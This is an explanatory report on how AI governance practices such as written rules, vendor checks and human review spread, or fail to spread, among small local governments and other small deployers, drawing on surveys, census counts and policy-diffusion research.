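# How AI safety practices spread or stall across thousands of small deployers

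## Who are the small deployers, and which practices are supposed to reach them?

To keep their use of artificial intelligence safe and accountable, organisations can write rules for staff, question vendors, check a system's output before acting on it, keep records, and report failures. Advice on how to do this is plentiful, but little of it is for small organisations. Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) observe in *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* that most research and policy work on AI in government concerns federal agencies, states or large cities. Most governments are much smaller than these, as are most businesses, school districts and police departments.

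In January 2026, Alton Henley, dean of business at Montgomery College in Maryland, described an unnamed rural Indiana town of 1,200 people in *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own*, a commentary for the local-government news site Route Fifty. The town's clerk-treasurer does nearly everything, including running payroll, paying the town's bills, sending out utility bills, handling building permits, taking council minutes and taking calls about potholes. She is also, by default, the technology officer. She gets her information about AI from newsletters she has no time to read and from vendors whose products suit places ten times the size.

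Suppose the town's clerk-treasurer starts using a free chatbot to draft letters and summarise council papers, as Henley reports that small-town employees already do, and the town's billing software vendor switches on a feature that flags unusual meter readings. The town now has two AI systems. Someone should decide whether residents' account details may go into the chatbot, and ask the vendor how often its flags are wrong. Someone should also read the letters before they go out, investigate any flag before a household gets a shut-off notice, record mistakes, and know how to return to the old way of billing. All of these tasks fall to the clerk-treasurer, and nobody else is there to check her work.

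### Terms

The town is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, as opposed to the *developer* that builds it. It is a *small deployer* because no one on its staff works mainly on technology, law or risk, so any oversight is an extra task for someone with another job. Staffing only loosely follows population, so a township of 12,000 with a secretary and a road crew is a small deployer, while a resort town of 3,000 with its own IT manager is not.

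An *oversight practice* is something an organisation does to keep its AI use safe and accountable. *Adoption* means formally accepting a rule, for example by a council vote or a policy that staff sign, and *implementation* means doing what the rule requires. In a one-person office, implementing a rule is much harder than adopting it. The Indiana council could adopt an AI policy in ten minutes, but the clerk-treasurer would then have to find the hours to carry it out. If she can't, the town has *paper compliance*, meaning adoption without implementation. *Unmanaged deployment* is AI use with no written rule, no responsible person and no record. It can begin without any decision by the town, when an employee first opens a chatbot in a browser.

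*Diffusion* happens when one organisation's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it, as when the clerk-treasurer copies the next town's policy. If both towns adopt a policy in the same month because a state law requires it, that probably isn't diffusion, although the two cases look the same on a map of adoptions.

Four terms describe ways to spread a practice. A *template policy* is a ready-made internal policy that an organisation can fill in and adopt voluntarily. A *model ordinance* is a draft local law that an outside group writes for councils to enact. A *mandate* is a higher government's law requiring lower bodies or private deployers to adopt a practice. A *risk pool* is an insurer that many local governments own jointly to share liability costs, and it may attach conditions to its cover.

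### A ladder of practices

Oversight practices can be ranked roughly by how much time they take. The times below are estimates, not measurements, for an office of about five people using two or three AI tools for ordinary clerical work.

| Practice | What someone has to do | Staff time (estimate) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Set down which tools staff may use, what data must stay out of them, and who answers questions | 2–5 hours from a template, 2–3 days from nothing | Plain writing, and a short look by a lawyer |
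| List of tools in use | Ask every employee, go through software invoices, look for AI features inside existing programs | Half a day, then about an hour each quarter | Familiarity with the office's software |
| Vendor check | Read the contract, ask where data goes, what testing lies behind the accuracy figures, and who pays for errors | 1–2 days per vendor, and again at renewal | Contract reading, some privacy law, enough technical knowledge to judge the answers |
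| Human review of outputs | Read and correct outputs before anyone acts on them | Minutes per output, for as long as the tool is in use | Knowledge of the subject, and the standing to overrule the tool |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Keep a log, recheck a sample, tell the vendor and any outside body about failures | 1–3 hours a month, and days after a serious failure | Judgement about what counts as an incident, simple statistics |
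| Ability to stop a system | Secure a right to leave the contract, keep a manual fallback working, settle who decides | Several days per system, then a yearly rehearsal | Negotiation, knowledge of the operation, authority |

The order of the ladder is not strict. Human review can take more hours than any other practice on it. Reviewing twenty outputs a week at five minutes each takes about 87 hours a year, or more than two working weeks. Monitoring and the ability to stop a system rank higher because they require skills and powers that an office cannot gain by working longer hours.

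The written rule and the list are mostly one-off jobs that a conscientious clerk can do alone. The vendor check is harder, because she can ask the questions but may have no way to judge the answers. If the billing firm tells her that its system reads meters correctly 98 percent of the time, that still means ten wrong readings a month for 500 accounts billed monthly, and the figure may come from newer meters than the town has. A buyer with a technical colleague would probably ask about the meters, but she has no such colleague, and the salesman has no reason to mention them.

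Human review works only if the reviewer would notice a mistake and feels free to act on it. In a larger organisation, one person can draft and another can check, just as auditors want one employee to write the cheques and another to reconcile the bank account. Very small offices have long struggled to separate those accounting duties because they have too few people, and they face the same problem when reviewing AI output.

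A town can stop using a chatbot by closing the tab, but to stop using billing software it needs its data in a usable form, a contract that allows it to leave, and an employee who remembers how to do the work by hand.

Some practices depend on more basic ones. A deployer cannot check a vendor whose product is missing from its list of AI tools, and an incident report needs someone to receive it. But a deployer cannot always adopt these practices gradually. A four-officer police department that buys a face-matching tool needs nearly all of them on the first day, whereas a library that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot may need little more than a written rule and someone to read the drafts carefully.

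According to Henley, federal guidance tends to travel through professional networks that small towns like the one in Indiana do not belong to, and state guidance often assumes a town has a city manager to read it and an IT director to put it into practice. Silva and colleagues say that governing AI takes far more organisational capacity than using it, which can be as simple as opening a browser.

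### How many there are

Henley's figures for small towns conflict. The commentary gives more than 16,000 municipalities with under 5,000 people, and later more than 10,000 with under 1,000 plus another 4,000 between 1,000 and 5,000, which makes about 14,000. Official figures favour the lower number. Adding up the regional counts in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026) gives this distribution:

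| Residents | Cities and towns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 14,624 | 75% |
| 5,000–49,999 | 4,049 | 21% |
| 50,000–249,999 | 719 | 4% |
| 250,000 or more | 91 | 0.5% |
| All | 19,483 | 100% |

Henley's 16,000 may be a count of places with under 10,000 people. Cohen, Hatchard and Wilson (2015), in *Population Trends in Incorporated Places*, counted 16,494 of those in 2013. Nearly a third of all incorporated places had fewer than 500 residents in 2023 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024). Almost half of the towns with under 5,000 people are in the Midwest.

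Cities and towns make up only a fifth of local governments. The Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counts 91,438 local governments in 2025: 19,489 municipalities, 3,031 counties, 16,184 townships, 12,535 independent school districts and 40,199 special districts, which are separate governments for services such as water, libraries or fire protection. Special districts are the only kind that has grown in number since 2022, by 644.

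Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, counting townships as well as boroughs and cities. Silva and colleagues report that nearly 90 percent of them have fewer than 10,000 residents, with a handful of employees who handle everything from procurement to payroll. The Census Bureau counts townships separately, so Pennsylvania's total isn't directly comparable to the national figure of 19,489 municipalities, which leaves out thousands of small governments that do much the same work.

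The National Center for Education Statistics' *Number and percentage distribution of regular public school districts and students* (2021) lists 13,349 regular districts in 2019–20. Of these, 6,204 had fewer than 1,000 students, including 2,532 with fewer than 300.

Police agencies are smaller still. Gardner and Scott (2022), in *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018*, found 17,541 agencies, 7,055 of them with fewer than ten officers (counting each part-time officer as half). Of the 11,824 local police departments, 8,246 served under 10,000 residents. The 4,301 departments that served under 2,500 people had 2,158 full-time civilian employees among them, about one for every two departments, so most had no records clerk or analyst who might keep a log of AI use. The share of agencies with fewer than ten officers has fallen, though, from 53 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in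 2018.

Hospitals are fewer, at around 6,000 nationwide. More than 1,300 of them are critical access hospitals, a Medicare category for mostly rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds.

Private firms outnumber all of these combined many times over. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) puts the number of small businesses at 36.2 million, against 21,041 large ones. Of the small ones, 29.8 million have no employees. A solo lawyer or self-employed bookkeeper is the clearest case of a small deployer, since one person uses the tool, reviews its output and is responsible for it. The other 6.4 million have paid staff, but the official category is too wide here because the Office generally treats a firm as small up to 499 employees, and a company of 400 may well have an IT department and a lawyer.

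None of these censuses records whether an organisation employs anyone to handle technology, law or risk, so size has to serve as an imperfect proxy.

### Counting organisations and counting people

If every city of 50,000 or more carried out the whole ladder and no other local government did anything, the practices would reach 4 percent of cities and towns but nearly 39 percent of the country's population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Latest City and Town Population Estimates of the Decade* (2020) counted 780 such cities in 2019, with 127.8 million residents. If only places under 10,000 were covered instead, the practices would reach 85 percent of cities and towns but 9 percent of Americans, based on the 2013 figures.

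The same gap turns up, in different widths, across the other kinds of deployer:

| Small organisations | Share of organisations | Share of people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and towns under 10,000 residents (2013) | 85% | 9% of the US population | Cohen and colleagues |
| School districts under 1,000 students (2019–20) | 46% | about 5% of students | National Center for Education Statistics |
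| Police agencies with fewer than ten officers (2018) | 40% | about 3% of full-time staff | Gardner and Scott |
| Small businesses (2026) | 99.9% | 46% of private-sector workers | SBA Office of Advocacy |

Business differs from the other sectors because small firms employ nearly half of the private workforce. A practice that only large companies adopted would therefore miss many workers as well as many firms.

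Population is the better guide for harms that grow with the number of residents, such as wrong bills or leaked records, and it favours starting with big cities. But it is a poor guide to the effort of reaching everyone else, because each small council has its own agenda and an overworked clerk. The average place with under 10,000 people had about 1,700 residents in 2013. New York City has 8.6 million, so one decision there covers as many people as decisions by roughly 5,000 average small councils.

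The population count also understates some risks. An officer in a three-person department can generally arrest people just as an officer in Chicago can, including people who are only driving through. Around 26,000 full-time officers work in agencies with fewer than ten. A mistaken face match by one of those agencies is as serious for the person jailed as a mistaken match by a large department.

Each person also deals with more than one deployer. Someone in a well-run city may send a child to a school district with no AI rules and see a dentist who has never thought about AI rules. More than a third of Americans live outside any incorporated place, according to the 2025 estimates in *America's City Population Characteristics & Trends* (2026), a page from the demographic data firm ProximityOne. They depend on a county or township for local services, so even a good city policy does not apply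 to them.

A percentage for AI policies in local government can therefore measure either the share of residents whose city has a policy or the share of governments that have one. When a large city adopts a policy, the first share jumps, but the second barely moves until thousands of small councils have adopted one too.

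## How many small governments have rules for AI?

Nobody has counted how many American local governments have an AI policy. A handful of surveys exist, most of them small, and nearly all covered places larger than the Indiana town with one clerk-treasurer.

The usual baseline is a survey from April and May 2024 by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for appointed city and county managers. It drew 635 responses, the vast majority from chief administrators or their assistants. ICMA's *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* reports that 9 percent of respondents had an organisation-wide policy or strategy on AI and 0.6 percent, or about four places, had a resolution from the governing body, so almost all AI rules were staff documents that no council had voted on. Sixty-nine percent had taken none of the steps ICMA asked about, which also included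 training staff, naming a committee and setting aside money.

Fifty-one percent of respondents reported no use of AI. Actual use was probably higher, because ICMA's list of uses included smart water meters, traffic management and chatbots for residents, but not ordinary office writing. A manager whose clerk drafted letters with ChatGPT had to tick "other", and the written answers under "other" are largely about drafting letters, grant applications and newsletters.

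Silva and colleagues published results in July 2026 from 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly. Most had no policy on it, and more than half of those without a policy said one would be valuable. Only two respondents said their leaders discouraged AI, while around two-fifths described their leaders' position as neutral or unclear. The sample was small and self-selected, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge, and it mostly leaves out places with fewer than 5,000 residents.

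In a survey of New York State municipal leaders, *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki (2025) heard from 52 leaders, a large share of them from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many of these governments already use consumer AI tools. The leaders were moderately comfortable with AI that gives residents information and much less comfortable with AI in democratic decision-making. These findings are about use and attitudes, so they don't help much in estimating how many small governments have rules for AI.

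The highest American figure for AI policies comes from Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments. *AI at the Local Level* (Grace, 2026) reports the company's survey of 109 public-sector leaders, including 54 municipal officials from 26 states and the District of Columbia. Of the 54, 33 percent had a defined AI policy or governance framework, 30 percent were writing one, 19 percent relied on informal practices and 15 percent had no guidance. ICMA ran the same results on its website as sponsored content. Grace gives no breakdown by city size. A software company's contacts are unlikely to be a random sample, and even with a random sample of 54, the true share with a policy or framework could be anywhere from about 21 to 47 percent.

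Surveys of technology staff have a more basic problem because they leave out small deployers, which by definition have no IT executive. For example, the Public Technology Institute surveyed more than 200 local-government IT executives in July and August 2024, and Smart Cities Dive reported that 53 percent were developing policies and frameworks for AI.

The Portland Press Herald analysed Maine's municipal codes instead of running a survey. Before March 2026, more than 20 of the state's nearly 500 municipalities had publicly acknowledged using AI, and about half a dozen (roughly 1 percent) had codified a formal policy. This count covers every town but misses staff policies that never entered the municipal code, and ICMA's results suggest that most policies are of that kind. The earliest adopters included towns as small as Norridgewock, which has about 3,200 people, as well as Gray, where the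 IT director pushed for a policy and wrote it with the help of AI.

| Source | Date | Who or what it covers | Size of places | Share with an AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMA | April–May 2024 | 635 local governments, mostly through their managers | All sizes, 41% from places of 5,000–24,999 | 9% |
| Portland Press Herald | Before March 2026 | Municipal codes in Maine | All sizes | About 1%, codified policies only |
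| Grace | Published March 2026 | 54 municipal officials | Not given | 33% |
| Silva and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 35 staff in Pennsylvania | Mostly 5,000–20,000 | Under half |

Policies probably became more common between 2024 and 2026, but the increase can't be measured by comparing the 9 percent and 33 percent figures for those years, because ICMA and Tyler asked different people different questions.

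### Twelve towns

Henley, in Route Fifty, wrote that only 12 of ICMA's respondents came from places with under 5,000 people, and that 92 percent of those places used AI. But ICMA reports on its survey page that just under 10 percent of respondents, which would be about 60, came from communities with under 2,500 people. The free summary has no results by size, and ICMA sells its *AI in Local Government Survey Dataset* separately. ICMA is the better authority on who answered its survey, so the 12 should be treated as Henley's figure. Henley also says that 83 percent of the 12 called AI a priority. That may include places that called it a low priority, since 81 percent of all respondents gave AI some priority if "low" counts.

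Taking the 12 as given, 92 percent means 11 users. The textbook formula for a margin of error breaks down with so few cases, and gives a range from 76 to 107 percent. The exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, works directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Its lower limit is the true share *p* at which a random sample of 12 would contain 11 or more users only 2.5 percent of the time:

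12*p*¹¹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹² = 0.025, which gives *p* = 61.5 percent.

The upper limit is the share at which 11 or fewer users would turn up 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − *p*¹² = 0.025, which gives *p* = 99.8 percent.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 61.5 to 99.8 percent. If ICMA's sample had included 60 small towns and the same proportion used AI (55 of 60), the interval would narrow to about 82 to 97 percent.

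The larger problem is that both intervals assume every small town had the same chance of being in the sample. Henley points out that professional associations survey their members, and most small towns aren't members. The associations email their questionnaires to city managers, but many small towns don't employ one, and some barely have email. Managers who answer questions about AI are also likely to be more interested in it than those who don't.

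Widening the interval does not correct the error from surveying only towns with professional managers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 15 percent of towns under 5,000 have a professional manager, and that 30 percent of those towns have an AI policy, compared with 2 percent of the others. The true share is then about 6 percent, but a survey of 1,200 managed towns would give 30 percent, with an interval of roughly 27 to 33. A smaller survey would have a wider interval around the same wrong number. That interval might include 6 percent by luck, but researchers could not work out from the answers how wide to make it. Even a survey of every managed town, with no sampling error, would leave the national share anywhere between 4.5 percent (if no other town had a policy) and 89.5 percent (if all of them did). The top of that range is implausible, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside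 the survey.

The bias fairly clearly inflates the share of towns with AI policies, since a town with a manager has someone to write one. Its effect on the figures for AI use is less clear, because many of the Maine communities in the Press Herald's count are small and rural, and their officials turned to AI because they were badly short of staff.

### A country that asks every municipality

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed all 1,788 prefectures and municipalities for *Adoption of Generative AI in Local Governments* (自治体における生成AI導入状況, 2026), asking about their situation as of October 31, 2025. All of them replied, so the results don't depend on a sample. The 2024 and 2025 editions give figures for December 2023 and December 2024, so readers can follow the gap between large and small governments over time.

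| Share that had adopted generative AI | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefectures (47) | 51.1% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Designated cities (20 big cities with extra powers) | 40.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| All other municipalities (1,721) | 9.4% | 29.9% | 45.6% |

At least in Japan, the gap can't be explained by who answers surveys. The gap between designated cities and other municipalities widened from about 31 points to 60 in 2024, then narrowed slightly once the big cities' share could rise no further. Older kinds of AI, such as software that transcribes meetings or reads handwriting, show the same pattern over a longer period. In the ministry's *Promoting AI and RPA in Local Governments* (自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進, 2025), every large body had adopted some form of AI by the 2021 fiscal year, when 35 percent of the others had. Three years later, the others had reached 58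 percent. The smaller bodies' most common complaint was a lack of people to do the work.

Smaller municipalities are catching up faster with generative AI than they did with AI overall. The share using any kind of AI took nearly three years to rise from 8 to 45 percent, while the share using generative AI rose by about as much in 22 months.

The ministry also asks about written guidelines for generative AI. In October 2025, 853 bodies had them, 198 were writing them and 737 had none. Two years earlier, only 359 had them. The published figures do not separate large bodies from small ones, but only 67 are large, so between 786 and 853 of the 1,721 smaller municipalities had guidelines, or 46 to 50 percent. This range is only four points wide because the survey covers every body, whereas the same reasoning left a range of 85 points in the American example.

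In Japan, 81 percent of the bodies that have formally adopted generative AI have guidelines for it, compared with 38 percent of those still running trials. The overall totals for adoption and guidelines imply that only about one in six of the bodies that haven't adopted it has guidelines. Every large body has adopted generative AI, but fewer than half of the others have, so the smaller ones are almost certainly less likely to have guidelines.

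Two features of the survey limit its usefulness as evidence about very small places. "Other municipalities" include both sizeable cities and villages of a few hundred people, and the ministry does not break the group down by population. The survey also counts only tools that an office uses as a matter of general policy, which excludes employees with private chatbot accounts and small teams that have started on their own. The Japanese figures therefore measure managed use well but miss most unmanaged use.

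English surveys are less informative about small places because English councils are large. The share of councils not using AI fell from 19 to 11 percent in a year, according to Peters's *AI use increases but barriers remain* (2025), which reports on the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) survey from the winter of 2024–25. UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI* describes another survey, from early 2025, in which 85 percent of the 37 county and unitary authorities were using AI and the rest were trialling or considering it. Parish councils would be the nearest match for a small American town, but they do not seem to be on the Association's lists. It sent a related survey, *Local government data capacity and capability*, to 325 authorities, none of them parishes. In that survey too, smaller councils responded less often, with 24 percent of districts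 replying compared with 39 percent of metropolitan districts.

A full count of small places is also feasible in the United States, because an existing Michigan survey could nearly provide one for that state. The University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) has surveyed all of the state's general-purpose local governments since 2009. There are 1,856 of them, according to CLOSUP's *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use* (2025), and 72 percent responded to its *Spring 2025 Michigan Public Policy Survey*. But the 2024 questions on AI were about policing and criminal justice. The spring 2026 questionnaire, CLOSUP's *Michigan Public Policy Survey (MPPS) Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), has eleven questions about large data centres, including whether the jurisdiction has an ordinance on them, and none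 about the jurisdiction's own use of AI. Adding a question about whether the jurisdiction has rules for its own use of AI would probably produce the best American figure available. Henley estimates that a national study, with a sample from the Census of Governments and outreach beyond email, would cost about $200,000 and take nine months.

### How AI gets into a small office

Town governments often start using AI without any of the purchasing steps that would give them a chance to check the vendor. In an ordinary purchase, such as a $40,000 billing system, the clerk collects quotes, a lawyer reads the contract and the council votes in public.

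The easiest way for government staff to reach AI tools is through a web browser. More than a quarter of the respondents in Silva and colleagues' study used personal, free accounts for work, even though more than half said their workplace had rolled out an official tool such as Microsoft Copilot. Sandra Fournier, who manages three small Maine towns, told the Portland Press Herald that she uses ChatGPT and similar programs to develop policies, polish ordinances, draft emails and help manage budgets of nearly $6 million. She says the results always need human review. When an employee uses a personal account, though, the town has no contract with the developer and no control over the settings, and if the employee leaves, it may lose the record of what they typed in.

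AI also comes in updates to software an office already has, sometimes years after the council approved the purchase. Local governments in Japan reported 153 Copilot installations and 74 Gemini installations to the ministry, of which 35 and 16, respectively, came with an office software package. The ministry treats these counts as rough because many respondents left the question on costs blank.

Other tools cost so little that buying them attracts little attention. Covington, Kentucky, reportedly launched a website chatbot for under $200, an example ICMA offers to small governments as a model. In Japan, local governments most often reported spending zero yen to introduce generative AI. A town that requires quotes or a vote only above a few thousand dollars could buy such a tool without either. Some tools also come without an individual contract to review. Japanese local governments reported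 741 uses of generative AI under a provider's standard terms and 616 under individual contracts or similar arrangements. These counts cover tools they had adopted, tried or planned to adopt officially.

The decision to use AI tends to come from staff. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports on a January 2025 survey of about 2,000 state and local employees for the MissionSquare Research Institute, in which 46 percent said they were using AI tools at work. In an interview with ICMA, Young said that more than half attributed the use of AI to their team's own preference, while about a third said their employer was telling them to use it. About 60 percent had received no training from their employer, and 28 percent said that AI results were rarely or never reviewed. Between 15 and 20 percent did not know whether their organisation regulated or prohibited AI, so a policy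 can exist without staff knowing about it. Most public employees work for large organisations, so these percentages may differ in an office of three.

Public employees generally report more AI use than their agencies do, as would be expected if AI enters mainly through employees. In a 2026 survey of more than 4,200 public-sector professionals by NEOGOV, which sells personnel software to governments, 21 percent of agencies reported actively using AI. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* describes Gallup polling in which 43 percent of public-sector employees used it at least occasionally. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, and in a survey of more than a thousand civil servants for the Hoover Institution, only one in four reported using generative AI for work.

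Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Fifty-seven percent thought their government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make them. The majority may have been right in one sense, because a council can go for years without an AI decision on its agenda while its staff use AI every day. A purchasing rule would not change that, but a written rule for staff would at least apply to employees who use AI in a browser.

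### Use is ahead of rules

ICMA's survey, the Maine count and the Pennsylvania survey all found that more governments use AI than have rules for it. The gap is probably wider than the manager surveys show, because everyday office use goes unreported and the managers who reply are more likely than most to have written a policy. The finding is well supported for small governments with some professional staff, and probable for the rest.

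No one knows how many of the 14,624 cities and towns with fewer than 5,000 people have a written rule for AI. Maine's 1 percent leaves out staff policies, and Tyler's 33 percent comes from officials whose cities could be any size. The true figure for the smallest places could be close to either.

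## Why does a policy spread from one local government to the next?

When a town such as Norridgewock adopts an AI policy, officials in nearby towns may copy it, wait to see how it goes, or never hear of it. Little research covers how AI rules spread between local governments, but political scientists have studied the spread of other local policies, from fluoridated water to living wages, since the 1960s. One of the most careful attempts to separate the reasons for following a neighbour is Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), which tracked three kinds of rule from 1975 to 2000 in all 675 US cities with at least 50,000 residents: limits on smoking in government buildings, on smoking in restaurants, and on young people's access to cigarettes.

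### Four mechanisms

*Learning* means officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have worked. *Economic competition* means they weigh what they might gain or lose if their neighbours do something different. For example, a council may put off a restaurant smoking ban because it fears diners will drive to the next town. *Imitation* means officials copy a place they admire in order to resemble it, without much thought for the results. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

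*Coercion* comes from a higher level of government. Shipan and Volden measured it by recording whether the state had its own smoking law that covered the city, and whether the state had barred or limited local rules (preemption). Either one gives a council less reason to act, so they expected coercion to lower local adoption. Because they didn't measure states ordering cities to act, their results can't show how well a mandate works.

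To tell the mechanisms apart, they gave each city one row of data per year for each kind of rule. The outcome is 0 if the city did not adopt the rule that year and 1 if it did, after which the city drops out of the data for that rule. With *p* as the chance of adoption in a given year, the full model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 3.20*L* − 0.032*C* + 0.456*I* − 0.345*S* − 2.75*P* + controls

*L* stands for learning, *C* for competition and *I* for imitation, while *S* and *P* are the two kinds of state action. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each coefficient converts into a percentage change in the odds. For example, raising *L* by ten percentage points multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>0.32</sup>, or 1.38.

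| Mechanism | Measure | Change in the odds of adoption, with the other mechanisms in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (*L*) | Share of the state's population in cities that already have the rule | 38% higher for every 10 points |
| Competition (*C*) | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the rule, divided by the city's own population | 26% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
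| Imitation (*I*) | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the rule | 58% higher if it does |
| Coercion (*S*) | Whether a state law covers the same ground | 29% lower if it does |
| Coercion (*P*) | Whether state law bars or limits local rules | 94% lower if it does |

The model can separate the mechanisms because cities can match on one measure and differ on another. Two cities in the same state have similar chances to learn from other cities there, but only one may have a larger neighbour with a smoking ban. If neither a town nor a neighbouring city five times its size has a ban, the town scores 5 on competition and the city scores 0.2. The controls include income, education, city size, the state's smoking rate and whether the state grows tobacco, so that two rich, health-conscious cities acting alike don't automatically count as one following the other.

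When Shipan and Volden tested imitation without the other mechanisms, a city whose nearest larger neighbour had the rule appeared to have three times the odds of adopting it. In the full model, the odds were only 58 percent higher, mainly because of the added learning measure, so much of the apparent copying was part of a wider movement across the state. When they replaced each measure with its value from two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. That fits the idea that officials copy an admired neighbour quickly or not at all.

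Adoption was slow. The average chance of adoption in any one row of the data was 1.5 percent, and 58 percent higher odds would raise that to about 2.4 percent.

The measure of learning is the least direct, because it shows how much experience officials could have drawn on but not whether they looked at any of it. Shipan and Volden defend using it for smoking rules on the grounds that cities seldom repealed the rules and health researchers found them effective. More generally, adoption records alone can't distinguish learning from similar decisions made independently. Pereira's *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy* (2022) describes this problem for governments run by the same party. Their voters have similar interests and demands, so officials may try the same solution at the same time without learning from each other.

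### Smaller cities

City size changed three of the four mechanisms. Each additional 1 percent of the state's population living under a rule raised the odds of adoption by 3.2 percent in a city of 50,000 and 4.7 percent in a city of 500,000. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference to larger and more professional governments being better able to learn. Imitation was weaker in larger cities. A larger neighbour's rule raised the odds by 59 percent in the smaller city and 34 percent in the larger one, and had no effect at around 1.2 million residents. Competition from an equally large neighbour without the rule lowered the odds by about 4 percent in a city of 50,000, but this effect disappeared at 147,000.

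In the main results, large and small cities responded about equally to state laws, although the researchers had also expected small cities to be easier for a state to deter. In further analyses mentioned in a footnote, very small cities were somewhat easier to deter, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the other differences.

Extending these trends down to the Indiana town of 1,200 people gives results that are hard to believe. The model assumes that every additional resident makes the same difference, so a town with one clerk-treasurer would respond almost exactly as a city of 50,000 does. Going from 50,000 residents to 1,200 lowers the learning effect from 3.2 to 3.1 percent and raises the imitation effect from 59 to just over 62 percent.

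### What officials could learn about an AI rule

Anyone eating in a restaurant can tell whether people are obeying a smoking ban, and the owner can check its effect on sales. By contrast, an AI rule usually helps by preventing something, such as a leak of residents' account details.

Suppose, for illustration, that a town without a rule has a 2 percent chance each year of an AI mistake serious enough for its neighbours to hear about, and that a written rule cuts this to 1 percent. A clerk watches ten neighbouring towns for five years. If none of them has a rule, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that she hears of no mistakes. If all of them have one, the chance is 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰). She would therefore learn very little about whether the rule works from hearing of no mistakes in five years. A researcher would have to follow about 2,300 towns with a rule and 2,300 without one for a year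 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

Learning should therefore do little to spread AI rules, at least until somebody collects incident records from thousands of places. Officials can still learn smaller things from a neighbour, such as how long the policy took to write and whether staff complained about it. Those details may persuade a nervous council, but they aren't evidence of whether the rule prevents harm.

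Competition should matter even less. A rule about what the clerk may type into a chatbot doesn't drive customers to the next town, so the council has no reason to delay it for fear of losing business. An ordinance restricting AI in local businesses would be different, because their owners could threaten to move.

Imitation is therefore the most likely way for AI rules to spread without outside help. A larger neighbour's policy is often public and takes almost no effort to copy. If AI rules spread as the smoking rules did, most of the copying should happen soon after the larger city acts. But the copied policy may not suit the smaller town. A policy written for a city of 80,000 might require the chief information officer to approve every tool, and a town of 1,200 that copied it unchanged would have a rule nobody could carry out. *City Learning*, a survey of US mayors, found that mayors sometimes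 look to highly respected "high capacity" cities instead of nearby and similar ones, which makes a bad fit more likely.

As for coercion, a state law that barred local regulation of AI would probably stop most local AI ordinances, judging by the experience with smoking laws, though a town might still be free to set rules for its own staff. A state law that covered towns directly might also reduce the number of local policies while bringing more people under a rule, so a fall in local adoption wouldn't necessarily be bad.

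The threat of preemption can temporarily speed up local adoption. North Carolina's legislature preempted local smoking rules but gave localities three months to pass their own first. Shipan and Volden report that localities passed 89 rules in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before. Many of these localities had presumably been willing to act for some time but had no urgent reason to do so until the deadline.

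### Does local action push a state to act?

A state law can reach every town at once, so it matters whether local adoption makes a state law more likely. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Shipan and Volden tested two opposite possibilities using the same three areas of smoking policy. Local rules might *snowball*, because state legislators see that the policy is workable and restaurant owners have a reason to want the same rule everywhere. Or they might act as a *pressure valve*, because the people who wanted the rule most now have it where they live and stop campaigning.

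Across all states, Shipan and Volden found no clear effect of city rules on state laws, but the effect differed greatly between legislatures. Where legislators earned no salary, the yearly chance of a statewide restaurant law fell from 4 percent when no city had a rule to nearly zero when half the population lived under one. Where they earned $70,000, the chance rose from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent. At $35,000, it stayed at about 2.5 percent regardless of local rules. Higher pay here indicates a full-time legislature with staff who can study local experience. On a broader index of professionalism, the pressure valve effect, in which local rules make a state law less likely, was stronger in just over half the states, and the two effects roughly balanced in about a third.

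The strength of the health lobby seemed to matter in a similar way. For each additional 1 percent of the public covered by local rules, the odds of a state law rose by just over 2 percent where health groups were among the ten most influential lobbies, and fell by more than 3 percent where they weren't in the top twenty. This evidence is weaker, because when Shipan and Volden analysed the three policies separately, the pattern held clearly only for laws against selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

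For AI rules in small towns, the more worrying possibility is the pressure valve, where local policies reduce the demand for a state law. The smoking-ban study measures local adoption by counting residents, so large cities weigh heavily in it. AI policies in a few dozen large cities could satisfy most of the people asking for rules, and a part-time legislature might then drop the subject while nearly every small council still has no policy. The comparison assumes that people are asking for AI rules. Smoking bans had organised supporters in many states, and a policy on how town staff use chatbots may never attract many.

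Financial pressure from a higher level of government worked more reliably. In 1992 Congress threatened to withhold certain federal grants from states that failed to curb cigarette sales to minors. Shipan and Volden estimate that the threat tripled the odds of a state adopting a law on selling cigarettes outside their original pack. It had no such effect on laws about smoking in restaurants or government buildings, which the threat did not cover.

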